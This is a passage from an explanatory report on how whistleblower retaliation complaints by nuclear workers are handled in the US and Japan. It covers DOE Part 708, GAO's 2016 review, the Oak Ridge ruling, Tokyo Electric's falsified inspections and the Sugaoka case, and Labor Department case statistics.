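The two procedures differ most in what happens if the department is slow or unhelpful. Under Part 708, an employee cannot move a delayed case to federal court. If the employee wins, the department may order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, but none of these remedies is mandatory. According to GAO, the employee also cannot enforce an order. A federal court dismissed one whistleblower's attempt to make the department enforce an earlier version of the rules.

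Part 708 is hard to use without a lawyer. In a random sample of 30 complete case files, GAO found that 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the contractors' responses. An investigator dismissed one complaint as too vague. When the employee supplied more detail on appeal, she lost again because the new account did not match her original one.

In another case, the office rejected a claim from an employee who said a contractor was changing classified drawings of nuclear weapons without the required approval. The department's Inspector General later found that the contractor had done so. Complaints still fail over missing details. In 2026, a department field office dismissed one partly for lacking information that Part 708 requires, and the employee appealed in July (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026).

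### Who pays the lawyers

Most of the contracts let contractors recover reasonable legal costs from the department, including settlements. Officials told GAO that the department usually pays these costs provisionally during a case and makes a final decision when it ends. Employees pay their own legal costs, or give up part of any award to a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds.

The 2005 limit on these refunds, whose text the Department of Labor reproduces, covers only costs that a contractor incurs after losing before a Labor Department judge, before the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals, or in a final court judgment. If a contractor spends $300,000 defending a claim through the end of the hearing, loses, and then spends another $100,000 on an unsuccessful appeal, the 2005 law blocks repayment of only the $100,000.

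If the same contractor settles the day before the ruling, the limit does not apply, though the department can still refuse costs it considers unreasonable. A contractor that expects to lose therefore has a financial reason to settle late, after a long defence has worn down an employee with less money.

### GAO's review of 2016

Three senators asked GAO, by then the Government Accountability Office, whether contractor employees could raise concerns without fear. Between June 2014 and July 2016, its auditors visited Hanford, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Savannah River in South Carolina. They also examined 87 Part 708 cases from ten large sites and the department's workforce surveys. The cases illustrate ways the procedure can fail, but they were not a representative sample and cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

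GAO judged that the department's independent reviews were sound but that many of the contractors' self-assessments were not. Some surveys had response rates as low as 5 per cent. Contractor officials said that some workers doubted the surveys were anonymous, so the workers with the most to fear were probably the least likely to answer.

Even surveys with good response rates could be interpreted generously. The contractor at the Waste Treatment Plant drew positive conclusions from its surveys of 2012 to 2014, in which between 63 and 74 per cent of respondents agreed that they could raise concerns or challenge anyone without fear of the consequences. In 2014 the department's independent reviewers found that 72 to 80 per cent agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, but rated this result "in need of attention". In the contractor's least favourable result, 37 per cent of respondents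 did not agree that they could speak freely. That is close to the share of Millstone employees who, in 1996, did not trust their managers enough to raise concerns willingly, although the questions were different.

The internal channels had conflicts of interest. Some contractors placed their employee concerns programmes in the personnel or legal departments, which also handle layoffs and fight retaliation claims. One programme manager told GAO that she had confirmed an allegation of safety violations, and that the contractor's top lawyer then pressed her to change her conclusion. Employees who distrusted their employer could go to the Department of Energy's programme, but it could send the concern back to the contractor without asking them. At one site the Department of Energy transferred or referred 40 per cent of the concerns it received, most often because it thought the contractor was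 better placed to investigate.

The department had rarely penalised contractors for retaliation, issuing two violation notices in 20 years. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to treat retaliation over nuclear safety as a violation of its safety rules, although it had done so before. It had no clear definition of a chilled work environment and had done little or nothing to penalise contractors for creating one. One contractor had fired an employee, allegedly because she cooperated with GAO's review. "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them," another worker said, as quoted in POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*.

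GAO made six recommendations, most of which asked the department to improve its own rules and oversight. Hanford Challenge (2016), a local watchdog group, thought this would fail because the department had so often promised to reform itself. Energy Secretaries had declared "zero tolerance" for retaliation throughout the 1990s, yet witnesses at a House hearing in May 2000 were still describing new cases. The group wanted Congress to add punitive damages and let employees take their cases straight to a jury.

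### Changes since 2016

The department has carried out four of the six recommendations, according to GAO. Since January 2017 its rules have stated that it can fine contractors and subcontractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety. Its enforcement staff must check Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter for possible cases. The department revised its order on employee concerns programmes in 2019, and reviewers now check that each contractor's programme is separate from its personnel and legal departments. Under a 2018 policy, organisations should let employees raise concerns without fear, but the policy describes the steps against a chilled work environment only in broad terms.

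These changes came slowly, and nearly eight years after the review, Senator Charles Grassley complained to the department that three recommendations were still open. The department never fully evaluated a pilot program in which its Inspector General investigates retaliation so that employees don't need a lawyer. Congress still made the program permanent in December 2016.

The recommendation that remains open is for regular, independent measurement of whether employees are willing to speak up. In *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, Diane LoFaro, who helped lead GAO's review, told the Center for Public Integrity that contractors' assessments of their own openness were the problem. The department carried out 11 safety-related assessments in the 2025 financial year and has been checking the quality of contractors' surveys. GAO regards this as substantial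 progress, but much of the work still consists of improving surveys that the contractors run.

### The Oak Ridge ruling of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) praised United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR), the contractor dismantling old nuclear buildings in Tennessee, for more than 1.3 million hours of safe work. Nine days later a judge found that UCOR had illegally punished employees who challenged its managers, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026).

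One of them was Patricia Sexton, who operated equipment at the site's landfills. In October 2022 she told UCOR's president that the landfill had no water truck available to keep down dust. She also said she would stop filling in the company's voluntary safety cards unless managers fixed the problems workers reported on them. Two days later UCOR gave her a final written warning for refusing to follow safety procedures. It was her first disciplinary action, and nobody had interviewed her beforehand. The judge found that UCOR had also transferred, suspended and fired employees, mostly between October 2022 and April 2023.

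The ruling did not establish that UCOR had falsified safety records or mishandled radioactive material. It also does not contradict the department's figures, which cover a later period and measure accidents, since a site can have few injuries even when its workers are afraid to complain.

Christal Key, the National Labor Relations Board judge, decided the case under general labour law, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they report a breach of nuclear rules. A complaint about landfill dust might not have qualified under Section 211. UCOR had done better under the Energy Department's own procedure. In March 2024, a judge there rejected a complaint from Jon Sharpe, who said the company had fired him for reporting a danger (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *WBH-23-0002*, 2024).

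The first charge against UCOR dates from December 2022, but the Board's regional office did not issue a formal complaint until June 2025, according to the docket in the NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*. Key's decision is not yet final. In late November 2026, the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* still listed the case as awaiting a Board ruling.

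## Falsified inspections at Tokyo Electric and the exposure of the man who reported them

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, had worked for General Electric (GE) at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant run by Tokyo Electric Power Company. In December 2000, after he had accused the company, Japanese officials gave it documents bearing his signature. His report eventually exposed years of false inspection records and led the company's chairman and president to resign, but the public did not learn of it for more than two years.

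### What Sugaoka reported

Sugaoka's main complaint concerned the steam dryer in Unit 1, a metal assembly that removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbines. GE had inspected the dryer for Tokyo Electric in 1989. According to a chronology by Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), his letter reached the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, then the nuclear regulator, on 3 July 2000. He wrote that the inspection had found six cracks, serious enough to require a new dryer, and that he had been made to sign a report that left them out.

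He also described an order to cut footage of cracks from a video meant for the regulator, according to Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses*. In November 2000 he sent the ministry another report, asking whether it knew that GE had dismissed an engineer for deliberately leaving a wrench inside a reactor.

Tokyo Electric's investigation later confirmed much of what he said about the dryer. In *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, the company acknowledges that it reported only the serious cracks and gave a false date for their discovery. It had repaired three other cracks by underwater welding without keeping a record, and had ordered GE staff to revise the inspection report. The list does not mention the video. Tokyo Electric could not confirm his account of the wrench, and considered the lost tool harmless.

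Sugaoka wrote eleven years after the inspection. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an account by critics of nuclear power, calls him a former GE engineer. If he had left GE before writing, he no longer risked dismissal, though he could still lose future work in the industry.

### How his name reached Tokyo Electric

Sugaoka gave the ministry his real name and address. In August 2000 he asked it not to reveal his identity, but by 13 November he had said officials could disclose it to "those concerned". On 25 December the ministry gave Tokyo Electric documents with his signature and records of his conversations with officials that included his name, as The Japan Times reported in *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

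The officials have a partial defence because he had changed his mind. But someone who agrees to be named may be thinking of investigators or his own employer, and may not expect officials to send his letter to the company he has accused. A review panel under the trade minister later called the disclosure extremely inappropriate, because the company did not necessarily need his name to investigate.

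The company might have guessed who wrote the letter even without his name. The day after it arrived, the ministry telephoned Tokyo Electric and asked about six cracks instead of two, a video made for the ministry, and a dryer installed backwards. Few people could have known all of this. The NRC sends a licensee a description of the concern instead of the allegation itself, but a description this detailed would also have pointed to the inspection crew.

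Norimitsu Onishi and Ken Belson of The New York Times (2011) wrote that the disclosure effectively blackballed Sugaoka from the industry. This kind of retaliation is hard to prove. If companies stop hiring an inspector who moves between contracts, there may be no dismissal for him to challenge.

The government punished the officials lightly. In September 2002 the trade minister, Takeo Hiranuma, reprimanded six of them, including Yoshihiko Sasaki, head of the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had taken over reactor regulation in January 2001. Sasaki offered to return a tenth of one month's salary, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear safety chief hit for leaking whistle-blower's identity* (2002). Hiranuma gave up a fifth of his pay for two months because the agency had failed to disclose the scandal.

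### Why the investigation took two years

For more than a year, the officials relied mainly on the accused company to investigate itself. Tokyo Electric answered the first questions within a day, using a microfilmed report that listed three cracks, and said it had reported the two that mattered. The company had replaced the dryer in 1991, so when officials visited the plant in September 2000, they could examine only records and scrapped parts. They found none of the alleged problems.

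Tokyo Electric's account of the investigation describes months of meetings and letters. The ministry kept the inquiry voluntary even after December, when it began treating Sugaoka's report as a formal disclosure. The wrench inquiry made no progress, partly because everyone was asking about Unit 1. GE established in May 2002 that the incident had happened at Unit 3.

The investigation progressed after the safety agency decided in October 2001 to question GE directly. GE found a 1989 dryer report that Tokyo Electric said it had not known about. GE had a duty of confidentiality, so in February 2002 it asked Tokyo Electric for permission to hand the report over, and Tokyo Electric agreed in March. GE then told the agency that other inspection reports might also have been altered. By May it had identified 24 more suspect cases, and in June it told Tokyo Electric that the utility itself had asked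 for the changes.

The regulator might have saved a year by approaching GE earlier, though a GE subsidiary had told Tokyo Electric in July 2000 that it no longer held the dryer records. Tokyo Electric was a customer with an interest in the answer, and the regulator did not ask GE directly. The review panel said officials should have spoken to Sugaoka and people connected with him early on, and used their legal power to demand a report from Tokyo Electric sooner.

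After the announcement, the agency said it had needed time to protect the whistleblower and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The first explanation is hard to accept because officials had given the company his name 20 months earlier.

An anonymous tip in 1998 about cracks at Daiichi Unit 2 had been no more effective. The ministry sent inspectors, but Tokyo Electric deleted the descriptions of the cracks from its report so that the inspectors would not see them. Sugaoka could at least answer further questions, and his second report gave the ministry another lead. To benefit from such a source, a regulator has to know his identity and keep it from the company.

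### Which records were false and which defects mattered

On 29 August 2002 the agency and Tokyo Electric announced 29 suspect cases, dating mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s. They involved 13 of the company's 17 reactors, at Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Tokyo Electric concluded that it had acted improperly in 16 cases, at 11 reactors according to its list. The agency also found no problem in 13 cases and sorted the other 16 as follows.

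| Agency's finding, October 2002 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Possible breach of duties to meet technical standards or keep records | 6 |
| Possible failure to report as the government had instructed, or a false report | 5 |
| Inappropriate conduct of the company's own inspections | 5 |

In its preliminary findings in September, the agency identified cracks in the core shrouds of five Fukushima reactors, and in the Unit 1 dryer, as the most serious problems. A shroud is a steel cylinder around the fuel that directs the flow of cooling water. At Daiichi Units 2 and 3 and Daini Unit 3, Tokyo Electric had concealed cracks that ran almost completely around the shroud. English versions of inspection reports often mentioned cracks that the Japanese versions omitted. At Daiichi Unit 1, workers used clamps to repair a pipe that sprays emergency cooling water on the core, then painted the clamps black to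 hide them.

Other cases were minor, such as worn wedges on pumps that still worked. The agency, Tokyo Electric and GE all said the defects posed no immediate danger. Eleven of the affected components were still in use, and GE's engineers judged them safe. Nuke Info Tokyo objected that the agency's assurance relied on the company's own calculations. The cracks may have been tolerable, but outsiders could not check this while managers hid them.

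Tokyo Electric attributed the concealment to pressure to finish inspections on schedule and return reactors to service. Maintenance staff had come to believe they did not need to report defects that were not dangerous. A government committee recommended requiring companies to assess, under clear standards, whether damaged equipment was still sound. Critics at Nuke Info Tokyo saw this as a way of relaxing the rules to cut costs.

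The most serious deception came to light after the August announcement, and Sugaoka had not reported it. A reactor's containment must be nearly airtight, and the one at Daiichi Unit 1 was allowed to leak no more than 0.5 per cent a day. During official tests in 1991 and 1992, workers pumped in compressed air to replace what was escaping, so the leak rate appeared lower than it was. Hitachi, a contractor, admitted taking part. The agency called the deception unprecedented and announced plans to suspend the reactor's operation for a year.

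Tokyo Electric's chairman, president, head of nuclear power and two senior advisers announced their resignations on 2 September, and the company disciplined 35 nuclear staff. It also had to stop reactors for new inspections. By the summer of 2003, these shutdowns had brought the region's electricity supply to a critical state, according to Hanaoka's *東電虚偽記載事件にみる原子力発電の社会的な受容*.

In 2007 the company disclosed nearly 200 further instances of falsified technical data at the three plants between 1977 and 2002 that the inquiries had missed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

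### What Japanese law protected then and protects now

Japan had no general whistleblower law in 2000, but a recent provision in its reactor law, Article 66-2, allowed people to report violations to the government. Officials had not settled how to use it. When they invoked it at the December meeting, Tokyo Electric asked them to establish a clear procedure first. On 26 January 2001, a month after the company had received Sugaoka's name, the agency finally told it that the provision, like Section 211, covered people other than a plant operator's own employees.

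Under the reporting system's stricter rules, set out in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力施設安全情報申告制度運用要領等の改正について* (2018), staff who leak an informant's details without good reason now face disciplinary action. Before disclosing anything that could identify an informant, officials must tell that person what they will disclose, why, and what harm could follow. Sugaoka's loosely worded consent would not meet that standard.

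A recent case went better. In February 2025 the authority received a report that Chubu Electric had selected data to understate the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. It began questioning the company in May, and Chubu confirmed the misconduct in December. The inquiry took ten months, less than half as long as Sugaoka's. The authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this case quiet to protect the whistleblower and the investigation, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

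The Whistleblower Protection Act of 2004 extended protection to other industries. It protected only current employees, and critics called it "toothless", according to Winston & Strawn's *Key Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act Require Stronger Compliance* (2020). Parliament strengthened the act in June 2020 and gave companies new compliance duties. By 2025 it also covered people who had left their jobs within the past year.

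Parliament amended the Whistleblower Protection Act again in June 2025, this time making some retaliation a crime. A person who dismisses or disciplines a worker for making a protected report now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The company can be fined up to 30 million yen. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, the law presumes that the report was the reason (Baker McKenzie, *Japan: 2025 Amendment to the Japanese Whistleblower Protection Act*). These provisions took effect on 1 December 2026, a date Nihon Jiji Shimbun had confirmed three days earlier in *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行* (2026).

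On paper this goes further than Section 211, which has no criminal penalty and no such presumption. The amendment also protects freelancers and prohibits unjustified attempts to identify a whistleblower, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. But the criminal penalties cover only dismissal and discipline, so they would not apply to a company that declined to hire an inspector again.

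Japanese whistleblowers also increasingly face damages claims from their employers, some for more than 20 million yen, according to News On Japan's *Whistleblowers Face Multimillion-Yen Lawsuits*. It is too early to know whether the new penalties will discourage retaliation.

### Whether heeding him would have prevented the 2011 accident

After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, some people saw Sugaoka's treatment as an early sign of the disaster. Onishi and Belson used his case to introduce what they called a "culture of complicity" between the industry and its regulators. *Safety is the victim in Japan's insular nuclear industry* (2011) quotes their article as reporting that this culture had left the plant especially vulnerable. Onishi and Belson also cautioned that investigators might need years to decide how much weak regulation had contributed.

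The accident began with a tsunami, and the defects did not cause it. Tokyo Electric had replaced the cracked shrouds in all three reactors that melted down, and twenty years earlier it had replaced the dryer Sugaoka reported. The false leak tests at Unit 1 look more relevant because they concerned the containment, but in 2002 the agency ordered a new test under its inspectors' supervision.

A better argument is that prompt action in 2000 might have produced a more independent regulator and a more honest company. The evidence for this is mixed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Fukushima accident was "a profoundly man-made disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented, as Democracy Now! reported in *As Japan Says Fukushima Disaster Man-Made, Preventable, Fears Grow* (2012). Tokyo Electric admitted that it had known its defences against natural disasters were inadequate but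 had not acted, partly because of a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until it improved them, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). Maintenance staff had similarly hidden cracks to keep the reactors running.

The authorities eventually acted on Sugaoka's report. The executives resigned and the government tightened its inspections, but the company left its tsunami defences inadequate for another nine years. That would probably have happened even if the authorities had acted two years sooner. An employee who told the regulator about the tsunami risk might have made more difference than one who reported a crack, but there is no evidence that anyone stayed silent about that risk because of what had happened to Sugaoka.

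## What happened to retaliation complaints at the Department of Labor

A nuclear worker who wants their job back under Section 211 has to start at the Department of Labor. In financial years 2018 to 2023, the department's investigators upheld only 2 of the 159 nuclear complaints they closed, and 43 ended in settlements. Delays were worse in the early 1990s, when a case could wait more than three years just for the Secretary of Labor's signature.

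### From complaint to final order

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the department's workplace safety agency, has investigated these retaliation complaints since February 1997. An employee can complain orally or in writing, in any language, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*. The employee must file within 180 days of the retaliation.

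OSHA first checks that the employee alleges a case the law covers. The employee must have engaged in protected activity, and the employer must have known or suspected it. The employer must then have taken an action that might deter a reasonable person from speaking up, in circumstances that suggest a link between that action and the protected activity.

The employee must honestly believe that the hazard exists, and a reasonable person with the same training must be able to share that belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. OSHA gives the example of a worker at a nuclear plant who has seen dust at his work site and knows that the night shift wore masks there. His supervisor refuses him a mask, so he stops work, and the law protects him. If the foreman then tests the air, finds no contamination and explains the result, the worker loses that protection unless he has good grounds for doubting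 the test. A janitor who will say only that an area "just isn't safe" probably has no protection, because the employer cannot investigate such a vague report.

If the complaint passes this check, OSHA asks the employer to respond. At this stage the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that protected activity was a contributing factor, while the employer must already prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. If OSHA upholds the complaint, it can order reinstatement and the law's other remedies, or additional measures such as a neutral reference. Either side has 30 days to object, and an objection suspends the order.

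The case then starts again before an administrative law judge in the Labor Department. Each side can demand documents from the other and call witnesses. OSHA's file does not automatically become evidence, and OSHA usually takes no part in the hearing, even when it has found for the employee. The employee now has to prove that protected activity more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The employer's burden stays the same.

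The loser can appeal to the Administrative Review Board, which decides cases on the Secretary's behalf and may decline an appeal. After a final decision, the loser has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals. That court hears no witnesses and reviews only whether the department applied the law correctly and had substantial evidence for its findings. An employee still waiting for a final decision after a year can move the case to federal district court, as Walter Tamosaitis did in the Hanford case.

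OSHA has to dismiss retaliation complaints that employees of the NRC and the Energy Department file against their agencies. Congress added both agencies to the law in 2005, but courts and the review board have held that it did not waive the government's immunity from such claims. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, reached that conclusion in *Peck v. Department of Labor* (2021). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, is an exception because the statute that created it allows people to sue it.

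### Vera English and the thirty-day deadline

Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *English v. General Electric* (1990), she complained to her managers and the NRC in early 1984 that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did not act, she did not clean a contaminated table left by the previous shift and marked the spots with red tape. A few days later she showed her supervisor that nobody had cleaned them.

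GE accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination and took her off laboratory work. It told her she would lose her job unless she found a post elsewhere in the plant, away from nuclear materials, within 90 days. On 15 May it confirmed its decision to discipline her. She found no other post, and her employment ended on 30 July.

English complained to the Labor Department in August, and an administrative law judge found that GE had broken the law. But the Secretary of Labor dismissed the case because she had missed the deadline. Employees then had 30 days to complain, and the Secretary counted from the notice in May, not from her last day in July. Under the 180-day limit that Congress adopted in 1992, she would have had until November.

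In March 1987 English sued GE under North Carolina law, partly for intentionally causing her emotional distress. The lower courts held that federal law barred this claim. They reasoned that a state lawsuit could get around three limits Congress had set: it had denied protection to employees who deliberately break safety rules, set short deadlines, and allowed punitive damages only against employers who disobey an order.

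In June 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that federal law did not displace English's state-law claim because such claims affected decisions about nuclear safety too remotely. The Court had already let the Silkwood family claim damages under state law. The Department of Labor notes in its digest of cases that the Court considered the statute's "paramount purpose" to be protecting employees, not nuclear safety.

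The Court let English continue her claim nearly six years after she lost her job, but it did not decide whether GE had wronged her.

### Where the time went

Until 1997 the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division investigated retaliation complaints. Only about 100 of the more than 60,000 complaints it handled each year were about retaliation, so most of its investigators had little practice with them. They had 30 days for each one and spent part of that time trying to arrange a settlement. In 1993 a team at the NRC (1994) reassessed how well the system protected whistleblowers. A senior Wage and Hour official told the team he was unsure that the division's investigations were good enough to prove retaliation at a hearing. The NRC's records showed that investigations took an average of about 80 days, though division officials assumed that their local offices met the 30-day limit.

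An employee who lost at this stage had five days to request a hearing, and some missed the deadline. Employees now have 30 days.

Complaints waited longest for the Secretary of Labor's final decision. In 1993 the Labor Department's Inspector General called the office that prepared these decisions a "burial ground". GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) reports that 178 cases had been waiting there for an average of two and a half years. In 129 of them, filed under various laws, workers said their employers had punished them for raising health or safety concerns. GAO also collected figures for the nuclear cases that passed through each stage between October 1993 and June 1996.

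| Stage | Cases | Settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 164 | 22 | 128 days |
| Judge's recommended decision | 118 | 49 | 271 days |
| Secretary's final decision | 217 | 74 | 3.3 years in 1994, 1.3 years in 1996 |

The rows overlap because one case could pass through all three stages in the period. GAO could not trace cases from start to finish because the offices used different case numbers. Adding the averages gives a rough total of more than four years for a case that went through every stage at the 1994 pace, and about two and a half years at the 1996 pace. By December 1996 the department had cleared the backlog, and the last stage was taking about four months.

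Delay also hurt employers, who faced unresolved accusations for years. But it let some of them escape an NRC fine, because the NRC had to act within five years of the violation and often waited for the Secretary of Labor's decision.

The law still sets a 90-day limit for the whole process. The NRC team considered this unrealistic and proposed 480 days, half of them for the judge, hoping that officials would try harder to meet a deadline they could keep. Labor's chief judge told GAO that 240 days was achievable with enough staff and some flexibility, but the chairman of the review board thought the 90 days proposed for its stage were too few, since the parties alone had 75 days to file their arguments. Congress did not adopt the proposal, but employees can at least take a stalled case to federal court.

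### How the complaints ended

Workers at power reactors filed 196 complaints with the Labor Department between 1990 and 1992. By the NRC team's count, 76 of these (39 per cent) had been settled or had led to a finding of retaliation at the latest stage they had reached. Workers at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar construction site filed 53 of the complaints, and 27 of those ended in a settlement or a finding. Without Watts Bar, the share falls to 34 per cent.

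In the same three years, the NRC received 433 allegations of retaliation at power reactors, more than twice the number of complaints to the Department of Labor. The numbers are not strictly comparable because one person can make several allegations, but many workers who told the NRC about retaliation apparently never sought reinstatement or back pay.

The newest figures cover only the investigation stage. They come from OSHA's statistics for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, which break down outcomes by law. The right-hand column combines all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces, including Section 211.

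| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Section 211 | All laws |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 43 (27%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 91 (57%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 17 (11%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Moved to federal court | 6 (4%) | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 159 | 19,003 |

Nuclear workers who filed retaliation complaints with OSHA did about as well as everyone else who did, including truck drivers and railway staff. Any problem with how the agency handles these complaints isn't specific to nuclear cases.

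The number of new nuclear cases fell from 31 in 2018 to 9 in 2022, then rose to 13 in 2023. In the early 1990s, workers at power reactors alone filed about 65 a year. The number fell partly because the industry now has fewer reactors and far less construction, which produced many of the old complaints. Employers may also treat workers better, or workers may have decided that complaining is pointless. The recent figures also leave out weak complaints that OSHA closed with the employee's agreement before opening a case.

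It is hard to say what has happened since, because in May 2026 the latest year on OSHA's data page was still 2023. The Labor Department has proposed another change in who investigates complaints. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, OSHA would keep 76 employees, about two-thirds of its whistleblower staff, to handle claims under its own workplace safety law. The department's civil rights office would apparently take over the other claims, including nuclear cases. The 1997 change was meant to give nuclear complaints to investigators who specialised in retaliation, so the effect of the new one would depend on whether those investigators moved to the civil rights office too.

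### Why a simple win rate misleads

Not counting settlements, employees won 2 of the 93 cases OSHA decided between 2018 and 2023, or 2 per cent. Counting every settlement as a win raises the figure to 45 out of 136, or 33 per cent. Neither figure measures how many of these employees had suffered retaliation.

An employer may settle because it expects to lose, or because a modest payment costs less than a hearing. An employee with strong evidence may accept a poor offer because she has no income. The NRC gave employers another reason to settle in 1994, when it decided that in less serious cases it would normally not cite an employer that settled before the hearing and posted a notice about it at work.

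Wage and Hour tried to settle complaints before looking into the facts, so its settlements are little evidence of who was right. OSHA, which was then handling similar complaints under other laws, normally waited to seek a settlement until it had enough evidence to think that retaliation was likely, so it counted its settlements as findings of retaliation.

OSHA's dismissals are not conclusive either. An employee whose complaint OSHA rejects can still win before a judge, and the agency's annual figures do not include those later outcomes. In those figures, about two-thirds of the nuclear complaints ended at the OSHA stage in dismissal or withdrawal, with no remedy on record.

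### A carpenter who won and a laboratory worker who lost

Nichols, a carpenter for Bechtel at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida, questioned his foreman about the procedures for handling radioactively contaminated tools. Bechtel then laid him off. He filed a retaliation complaint in 1987, and the Secretary of Labor ruled for him in 1992. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 1995 in *Bechtel Construction v. Secretary of Labor*.

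Nichols had raised the matter only inside the company, and his case arose before Congress amended the law to protect internal reports. That would have defeated his claim in the Fifth Circuit, where Charles Atchison had lost his award over the Comanche Peak welds. OSHA still cites Nichols's case to show its investigators that concerns raised with a supervisor count as protected activity. It took him about eight years to win.

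In *Trimmer v. Department of Labor* (1999), the Tenth Circuit ruled for the employer. Trimmer, a whistleblower at a laboratory, needed to find a different post there but did too little to look for one. According to the Department of Labor digest, the court held that he could not use his whistleblower status to avoid the consequences of his own inaction. Four years earlier, in *Kahn v. Secretary of Labor*, the Seventh Circuit had similarly rejected an employee's attempt to "hide behind his protected activity" when his employer had other reasons to dismiss him.

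These rulings seem right. If reporting a concern made people impossible to dismiss, workers who expected to lose their jobs would have a reason to report something, and supervisors would have a reason to distrust everyone who did. Supervisors told the NRC team that this already happened. The team accepted that some employees would abuse the system, but pointed out that a person's motive for raising a concern doesn't affect whether it is true.

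In 1995 the Secretary of Labor held that the law protects workers only from retaliation, not from unreasonable or arbitrary treatment, so an employer that treats all its workers badly can still win a retaliation case.

### What reinstatement and back pay were worth

Reinstatement is the law's main remedy, but OSHA's statistics do not show how many employees got their jobs back or how long they stayed. OSHA upheld only two nuclear complaints in six years, so it can have ordered reinstatement in at most two cases. Judges may have ordered it in others, and some settlements may have included a return to work. The Secretary refused to reinstate Atchison, and Tamosaitis settled for money.

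A delay of two or three years matters a great deal, because by then another person is doing the job, the construction project may have ended and the employee has probably found work elsewhere. Truck drivers have had a better law since the 1980s. OSHA can order a trucking company to reinstate a driver as soon as its investigation finds reasonable cause to believe he lost his job through retaliation, and the company has to comply while it appeals. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could order this without first holding a full hearing. At the time of the NRC team's report, OSHA also argued the driver's side at the hearing, so the driver did not have to prove the case alone.

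The team wanted orders in nuclear workers' favor to stay in effect when employers objected, and it wanted the Labor Department to defend its findings at hearings. In 1996 the department told the NRC that it supported having the power to defend its findings but would use it sparingly because of the cost. An employer can still suspend OSHA's order by objecting to it, and the employee usually has to argue the case without OSHA.

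Back pay covers wages lost since the punishment, normally minus what the employee earned elsewhere. Compensatory damages can cover other harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation. Employees who win recover their legal costs only when the case ends. The NRC team heard of employees who had mortgaged their homes and used up their savings to continue their cases. Many lawyers would be paid only if the employee won, possibly years later, so employees often had trouble finding one who knew the law. At least one employee who won had to sue in district court, without the department's help, to make the employer obey the Secretary's order.

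To reduce this hardship, the team suggested a "holding period", in which the employer would keep paying an employee until the Labor Department had finished its investigation. The NRC did not require this, but it promised in its 1996 policy statement to count such payments in an employer's favour when deciding on a penalty. Employers disliked paying people whose dismissal might turn out to be fair. Employees told GAO they would welcome the money, but some feared companies would use the arrangement to remove them from their work.

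The team concluded that the word "protection" could mislead employees, because the government did not shield them from retaliation and mostly left them to pursue their own cases. It also recognized that an accurate description of the process might discourage people from using it.

### Suing under state law

Since the *English* ruling, nuclear workers have been able to sue under state law as well. A state claim can offer a jury trial, punitive damages and more time to file. But the rules vary by state, and where no whistleblower statute applies, the employee has to bring an older kind of claim. English sued for emotional distress, which required her to prove that GE's behaviour was outrageous as well as retaliatory.

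New Jersey's broad whistleblower law can protect nuclear company employees who object to what their employer tells investors. A jury awarded $2.1 million in economic damages to the former chief financial officer of Holtec International, a nuclear services company, after finding that it had illegally fired him (Law360, *Ex-Holtec CFO Wins $2.1M Verdict On Whistleblower Claim*). Days before he was fired, he had objected to statements he believed were false and misleading in a document for a potential investor.

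The case had nothing to do with reactor safety, and Section 211 would almost certainly not have covered it. The award also doesn't show what a welder could expect, since economic damages depend largely on lost pay and a finance chief earns much more. A welder's back pay might be too small to interest a lawyer who works for a share of the award.

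## Settlements that paid nuclear workers to stay silent

In January 1987 Brown & Root, the main contractor at Comanche Peak, agreed to pay $35,000 to settle a retaliation complaint by Joseph Macktal, an electrician. In return, Macktal promised not to volunteer testimony about the plant's safety. Such agreements, which pay an employee to drop a claim and limit what the employee may tell regulators, are called restrictive settlements. The NRC banned them in 1990, after a Senate inquiry and a survey of the industry found others.

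### Why employers paid and workers accepted

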